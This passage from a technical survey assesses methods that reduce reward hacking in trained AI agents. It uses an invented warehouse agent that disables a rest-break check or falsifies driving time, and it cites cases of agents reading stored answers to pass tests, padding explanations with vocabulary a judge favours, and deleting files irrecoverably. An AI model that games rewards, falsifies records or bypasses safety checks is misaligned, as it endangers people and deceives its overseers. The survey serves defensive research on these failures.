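| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The safe run scores higher in the first two classes. In the benign class, the harmful run scores much higher, even though the rubric recorded the misuse of the tool. A request to ship more orders on time could well be classed as benign. Before any run took place, GPT-5.1 would also have to foresee that the agent might disable the rest-break check, and write a criterion against it.

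The results for agents are nonetheless good. Loye and colleagues trained three models and averaged their rates of unsafe behavior over four benchmarks, which cover harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and other failures. They compared RUBAS with a simple rule that rewards refusing harmful tasks and using permitted tools on other tasks. They measured ordinary usefulness with a test of calling software functions correctly.

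| Model | Risk before | Risk with the rule | Risk with RUBAS | Usefulness before | Usefulness with RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 15.9% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 24.8% | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | training failed | 28.2% | 68.4% | 71.0% |

The simple rule did nearly as well on Qwen3-14B, so much of the improvement there probably came from having any reward for safety at all. None of the four benchmarks is built around harmful actions that help reach a target. The training tasks were synthetic, and 2,000 of the 2,353 belonged to the harmful class. People who revised a sample of the automatic rubrics generally made them stricter, which suggests that the originals let some unsafe behavior pass.

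### When a correction moves the fault

A correction can remove the bias it targets and still leave the policy no better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this is a general risk of correcting one bias at a time. Reward models respond to several misleading features that tend to occur together, such as length, confidence and flattery. When a developer removes the reward for one, the policy is still rewarded for the others, and training reinforces those more strongly.

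A simple version of this can happen in the warehouse. Suppose the agent has three options. Action A is safe and scores 1.0, action B disables the rest-break check and scores 1.3, and action D records driving time as loading time, so that the check never triggers, and scores 1.2. The developer discovers B and subtracts 0.5 from its score. With equal starting odds and the earlier drift price of 0.1, the best policy changes as follows:

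| | A (safe) | B (disables the check) | D (falsifies driving time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 4% | 71% | 26% |
| After the penalty | 12% | 2% | 87% |

The penalty almost eliminates B, but the agent still keeps drivers from their breaks in 88% of its runs, down from 96%. A test on pairs of A and B would nevertheless show a complete success.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. At the highest strength, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training,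 so the penalty was responsible, plausibly because it discourages hedging and reward models tend to favor confident answers. An agent under the same penalty might leave out the admission that it disabled a safety check, though nobody has tested this.

The evidence for substitution comes from one small model and one reward model. Substitution wasn't universal even there, since flattery did not change significantly and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady.

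The paper's theoretical claim is broader. Lamparth and colleagues construct four situations that differ only in the policy's starting point. The correction works in the first, works but strengthens another bias in the second, moves the pressure elsewhere without any gain in the third, and overcorrects and does damage in the fourth. Every fixed test gives identical results in all four, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the test. The theorem proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

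A survey in the same paper suggests that developers would rarely notice. None of the 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to show that a bias had gone rather than moved. Twelve found that the trained policy improved, but didn't report the effect on a stated list of other biases. Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections. One cut the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on one benchmark. But among answers to the same prompt, the four best reward models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the old one.

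They recommend that developers run the corrected reward model through best-of-n or a short training run, then measure the results' true quality, length, confidence and flattery. Developers should repeat this with at least two starting policies from different model families. They should also report how much the correction changed the scale of the scores, because doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but doubles the pressure on the policy. These tests can only rule out substitution among the measured features. In the warehouse, those features would have to include driving hours, falsified records and the state of the rest-break check.

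By this standard the evidence for HARVE is weak, because it comes entirely from fixed pairs. Adv-RM and the evolving penalties have better support, since both were tested by training policies and measuring the results separately. With evolving penalties, the counselling policy improved on all five aspects of quality in its benchmark. The method can also add a new penalty when the policy moves to a new habit, so it suits the problem of substitution well.

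### Safe actions that lose out

Every method that lowers the scores of harmful actions can also lower the scores of safe ones. In the invented case, a weight of 2 rejected the harmful action but also rejected the second loading dock, which had a benefit of 3.0 and did no harm. A limit of 1.0 on each action would also reject the dock. A limit of 1.2 would reject the harmful action and allow the dock, but a developer would need a good idea of how large the cost model's mistakes are to choose that number.

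False alarms add up because most actions are safe. Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's actions are harmful, and that a cost model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags 45 harmful ones and about 498 safe ones, or eleven safe actions for each harmful one. These false alarms may barely reduce the agent's performance if it has other safe actions that work equally well, but they reduce it a lot if the flagged actions are the unusual and productive ones. A cost model probably misjudges unusual actions most often.

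The published figures measure this only in part. RUBAS lowered ordinary usefulness by 4.2 and 2.8 points in the two Qwen models and raised it by 2.6 in GLM-4.7-Flash. When Loye and colleagues left out the score for helpfulness, usefulness fell by 2.1 points and safety rose slightly. Leaving out the score for safe tool inputs lowered usefulness by 3.8 points and appeared to raise safety by 6.2. For comparison, they also trained GLM-4.7-Flash directly on pairs of good and bad runs, which cut its average risk to 6.9%, far below anything RUBAS achieved. That model would look best on the safety figures alone, but training had broken it, and it scored zero for usefulness.

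On the harmless prompts in the hard version of RM-Bench, six of the eight reward models edited with HARVE became more likely to prefer the helpful answer, and one of them improved from 60.7% to 85.4%. The other two became less likely to, and the larger drop was from 44.6% to 39.1%. Evolving penalties, by contrast, lower the scores of some good responses by design. Baldo and colleagues penalise counselling replies that begin with "Okay", which are acceptable, only because the policy had begun to open most of its replies that way.

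An agent can sometimes avoid the choice between harm and refusal by asking first. In one of the RUBAS examples, a user told an agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the agents trained by other methods deleted files that might have been impossible to recover, while the RUBAS agent pointed out the risk and asked for confirmation. A warehouse agent could ask the owner before changing the rest-break check. A test of a corrected reward model should therefore include a record of an agent that asks, and check whether that record scores higher than both B and a flat refusal to help with the schedule.

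## Methods that limit reliance on the score

Retraining, editing and penalties are meant to make the scores more accurate. A developer can also assume that some scores will stay wrong and limit the damage they do. Inoculation prompting does this by limiting how far the policy generalizes what it learns from a faulty reward. Other methods use several reward models, restrict how far the policy can optimize the score, or base the final decision on a check other than a score.

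### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. An early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), describes three ways to combine their scores. A developer can take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k) - \lambda\,\text{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

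Here Var is the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the three rules to invented scores from three reward models, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Action | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe action | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Harmful action, one model objects | 2.0, 1.8, −1.0 | 0.93 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
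| Harmful action, all three make the same error | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.8 | 1.90 |
| Unusual safe action, one model objects | 1.5, 1.6, −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.40 |

When one of the three models gives the harmful action a low score, the mean still ranks it above the ordinary safe action, but the minimum and the penalty reject it. The minimum works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the action. When all three models overrate it, none of the rules helps. In the last row, the minimum and the penalty are too cautious and reject a good action that one model underrates.

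Taking the minimum score across several reward models works only if their scores share a common zero. A Bradley-Terry model's zero point is arbitrary, so without an adjustment the minimum would mostly come from whichever model tends to give the lowest scores. Subtracting each model's average score on a fixed set of answers would fix this.

If three reward models each overrated a tenth of harmful actions, and their errors were independent, all three would overrate only one harmful action in a thousand. But models trained on the same comparisons are unlikely to make independent errors. If the labelers never opened the warehouse's system log, every model in the ensemble will learn to score 97% punctuality highly. Yue and Vance's majority vote of five judges failed for a similar reason.

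Ensembles also require extra memory and computing, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. The paper explores a way to estimate a single reward model's uncertainty with fewer resources.

### Dropping the cases that judges dispute

Newer work applies the same idea to judges that grade by a rubric. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions, using the same rubrics with each of five judges. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training. The choice of judge made a large difference, since the largest gain was about twice the smallest.

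Averaging two judges' ratings worked less well than using the better judge alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone led to a score of 0.296, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone to 0.338, and their average to 0.307. The researchers then added a rule for responses on which the two judges' ratings differed by more than about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. The rule replaces such a response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt, so GRPO makes the response neither more nor less likely. It applied to about 5% of the responses and raised the score to 0.347. Using the same rule with another pair of judges, and weighting each rating by the judge's confidence, led to a score of 0.364.

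The result is sensitive to the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the chosen threshold improved the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but the three others tested lowered it, in one case to 0.251. Choosing the threshold on questions from the same benchmark as the main results may also have made the method look better than it is. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the method's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

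Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that their rule could discard cases where only one judge correctly notices a safety problem. Suppose the warehouse agent makes eight attempts at the schedule, and both judges give 4 out of 5 to each of the seven safe ones. In the eighth, the agent disables the rest-break check, and one judge gives it 5 for punctuality while the other gives it 1 for the danger to drivers. The mean of 3 and the minimum of 1 are both below 4, so training on either would steer the agent away from disabling the check. If the developer drops the disputed attempt, the agent gets no training signal from it. The plain average would therefore do better here, although it did worse on HealthBench. A developer could also send disputed attempts to a person for review.

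### Staying close to the starting policy

Another approach leaves the score alone and limits how far training can follow it. The standard tool is the KL penalty, the charge for drift in the RLHF objective. By the earlier formula for the best policy, with $\beta$ as the price of drift and action B scoring 0.3 above action A, the warehouse agent ends up disabling the check this often:

| Rate before training | After training, weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) | After training, strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) |
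|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.13% |
| 5% | 51% | 6.6% |
| 62.8% | 97% | 70% |

The strong penalty works well for the agent that hardly ever disabled the check at the start. But no value of $\beta$ brings the rate below its starting value, because the reward model still scores B higher and the penalty only limits how far the agent shifts towards it. The last row starts from the violation rate of the worst agent that Li and colleagues tested. Keeping such an agent close to its starting policy would preserve its bad behavior.

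A KL penalty can also fail when the harmful action is rare but has a very high score. If the reward model scores an action 1.5 points above the alternatives and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the action's odds by about 3.3 million. An action that the agent took once in a million runs before training would then appear in about 77% of runs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showing that RLHF can still lead to reward hacking when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are too common to ignore.

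Laidlaw and colleagues derived a different penalty from their definition of a correlated proxy. Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_0)^2}{\mu_0}$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ is the share of time the new policy spends in each situation taking each action, and $\mu_0$ is the same for the starting policy. The sum runs over all combinations of situation and action. As before, $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, both under the starting policy. The penalty is zero for a perfectly correlated proxy and grows as the correlation weakens.

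The two measures of drift give very different weight to rare actions. The table compares the drift on each measure when an agent that makes a single decision goes from rarely taking a harmful action to taking it in 10% of runs.

| Rate before training | KL divergence | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 3.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 100 |

When the action becomes a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence roughly triples, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows about thirtyfold. ORPO is therefore much better at keeping a policy away from behavior that was almost absent at the start, but it gives little protection against an action the agent already took in 5% of its runs.

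### Training for the worst plausible reward

ORPO still maximises one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the starting policy. They find the function that gives the current policy the lowest reward, and train the policy to maximise that lowest reward. In the warehouse, one such function might agree with the reward model on most ordinary runs but give a very low score to runs where a check is disabled.

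The method never has to list these functions, because a formula gives the worst case. If the true reward is one of them, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

where $G$ is the policy's gain in proxy reward. Both gains are relative to the starting policy and measured in standard deviations. A gain of $G$ requires $\chi^2$ to be at least $G^2$, so the last square root measures only the drift beyond that minimum. Suppose that $r$ is 0.4 and two policies both gain 1 on the proxy. If one has a $\chi^2$ of 1.1, its true gain is at least 0.11. If the other has a $\chi^2$ of 1.5, the formula guarantees only that its true reward falls by no more than 0.25. Training would favor the first policy, even though a reward model scores the two equally.

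Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and tomato watering, and on a chatbot. Their policies did better than ORPO's under the worst-case reward, as expected, since the method maximises that reward. They were also competitive under the true reward. In a more independent test, the researchers drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several levels of correlation in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The new policies had higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of levels. In the chatbot test, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the starting policy and had a lower worst-case reward than the new method.

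Harm is most likely when a policy does something the starting policy never did, but the researchers excluded runs where this happened from the worst-case figures and reported separately how common such behavior was. The guarantee doesn't cover these actions either, because the correlation depends only on actions the starting policy took. The penalty for such actions is unlimited in theory, but ORPO's policies still took some of them because the network that estimates drift was inaccurate under the original training schedule. Training that network for longer made these actions much less common.

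The developer also has to choose $r$ without knowing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values in each simulation and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose $r$.

Even a perfect choice would guarantee only an improvement over the starting policy. If the starting policy disables the check in 30% of runs, a new policy that disables it just as often but loads trucks faster counts as an improvement, provided the true reward values faster loading.

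A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. It had the best worst-case results when the list of features was right, but its results were worse when the true reward used features missing from the list. A warehouse developer would therefore have to know that drivers' rest belongs on the list, but not how much weight to give it.

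### Hedging in best-of-n

A developer who selects among outputs without training the policy can take the equivalent precaution by selecting less aggressively. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs, to an auction, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so if it rises at first, it has at most one peak.

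The HedgeTune algorithm uses a sample of outputs with both learned and true scores to calculate where the true score peaks. It can tune $n$ or the strength, $\lambda$, of a gentler method called soft best-of-n, which picks each output with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the output's learned score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and at very large values of $\lambda$ the method is the same as ordinary best-of-n.

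In the earlier invented case, 0.5% of actions were harmful and scored 0.1 higher than the safe ones, and best-of-500 picked a harmful action 92% of the time. Soft best-of-500 with $\lambda = 10$ would pick one only about 1.3% of the time, which is still worse than the 0.5% from ignoring the reward model.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested hedging on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a reward model whose highest scores they had made inaccurate. When only the top 5% of scores were wrong, hedging gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50. They then followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Where more sampling eventually reduced the true reward, they could use hedging to find the best setting and avoid the decline. When a reward model's scores always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting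 gave them no weight.

Hedging depends on the true scores used for calibration. The researchers suggest getting them from a judge or a more powerful reward model, but either might also give a high score to disabling a safety check. The calibration sample also has to include examples of the harmful action. If an agent takes a dangerous action once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it.

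### Rules that a high score can't override

A fixed rule bars an action regardless of its score. The warehouse developer could reject any run whose log records that the rest-break check was switched off. Unlike a separate cost model, the rule needs no estimate of how bad this is, and it would stop action B even if every reward model gave it a high score.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that improves the written instructions for AI agents that review contracts and check legal compliance. One language model proposes a change to the instructions and another judges it, but simple mechanical checks can reject a change that the judge approves, and the judge can't overrule them. If an approved change lowers the agent's pass rate when it reruns its tests, the system reverses the change.

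In about fifty rounds, the system rejected or reversed thirteen changes. It reversed six of them after the new test run, including one that the judge had approved but that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three changes had told the agent to read files or run commands. In another case, an agent found the expected answer in a stored file and used it to pass a test that no legitimate answer could pass. Wahi recommends planting such impossible tests so that a perfect score serves as a warning. On one set of contracts, agents scored 100% when they could read the answers and 68.1% when they couldn't.

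Wahi also gives a reason not to rely on better instructions to the judge. A judge rated one piece of software 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, though the code silently discarded every error and contained passwords for live systems. Rewriting the rubric four times did not improve the judge's agreement with the reference ratings on 54 software projects. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. A model produced most of the reference ratings, so these results only partly measure agreement with people.

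All of this evidence comes from internal systems that outsiders can't inspect, and there was no comparison run without the checks. The system changed instructions rather than training a reward model, and the rules mostly protected the testing process, not people outside it. Two of the thirteen rejections enforced a stricter limit on added examples than the one the optimising model had been given, so rules can block work for poor reasons.

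The larger limitation is that rules catch only what the people who wrote them foresaw. Wahi's scan for dangerous instructions misses new wording because it recognises only known phrases. In the warehouse, a rule against disabling the check would not stop action D, the falsified driving time. A rule based on how long each truck moved would catch both B and D, but it would miss an agent that made drivers load boxes during their breaks. Rules about outcomes tend to cover more methods than rules about particular commands, but somebody still has to identify the outcome that matters.

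### Testing whether a gain survives

A developer can also test the evaluator by changing what it reads. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes software that makes edits to a response or an agent's record, some of which change the meaning. The score should change when the meaning does and stay the same otherwise. In preliminary experiments with four judges and four benchmarks, covering areas such as safety and agents' behavior, no judge was reliable across all four benchmarks.

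After training, the same idea can reveal whether a higher score reflects better work. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by rewording mathematical solutions. In one of Wahi's cases, an optimiser filled every explanation with vocabulary that the judge rewarded, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no change in how accurately the agent found defects. Rewriting the explanations in plain words would probably have shown that the gain came from the vocabulary.

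For the warehouse, a tester could replace the agent's phrase "removing a scheduling error" with "disabling the rest-break check" and compare the scores. If B's lead disappears, the agent's wording was responsible. If the lead remains, B could still be harmful, because the on-time share did rise to 97% and that gain should still raise B's score after any edit that changes only the wording. To test for harm, the tester has to change a fact, as in the four-cell test, and must therefore already suspect that the rest-break check is involved.

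Automatic monitoring during training has a related weakness, because some detectors need to know the true reward. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six detectors on agents in 15 simulated environments, including video games and robot control. On episodes that experts had labeled, the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of their flags were correct. Countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests but lowered performance by 9.1%, and the paper reports that this trade-off was harder to manage in more realistic settings. Two of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which is available in a simulation but not in a real warehouse.

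### What each method needs to know in advance

These methods differ most in how much a developer must know about a harm before it happens.

| Method | Knowledge of the harm needed | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, minimum score | None | At least one reward model gives the harmful action a low score |
| Dropping disputed cases | None | The judges disagree, and the agent seldom does harm already |
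| KL penalty or ORPO | None | The starting policy seldom does harm |
| Worst-case reward | None, or a list of relevant features | The same, and the assumed correlation is about right |
| Hedged best-of-n | True scores that count the harm | The harm appears in the calibration sample |
| Fixed rule | The action or a measurable outcome | The log records it accurately |
| Stress test | Which facts or wording to change | The developer acts on a bad result |

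The methods at the top suit harms that nobody has thought of, if those harms are rare or at least one reward model gives them a low score. They are a poor defense against a shortcut that is already common and scored highly by every reward model. If an agent disables the rest-break check in 5% of its runs, and all the available reward models learned from labelers who looked only at punctuality, the minimum score will favor the shortcut, and a drift penalty will at best hold it near 5%. A rule based on truck movements could stop it immediately, but somebody would first have to think of the harm to drivers.
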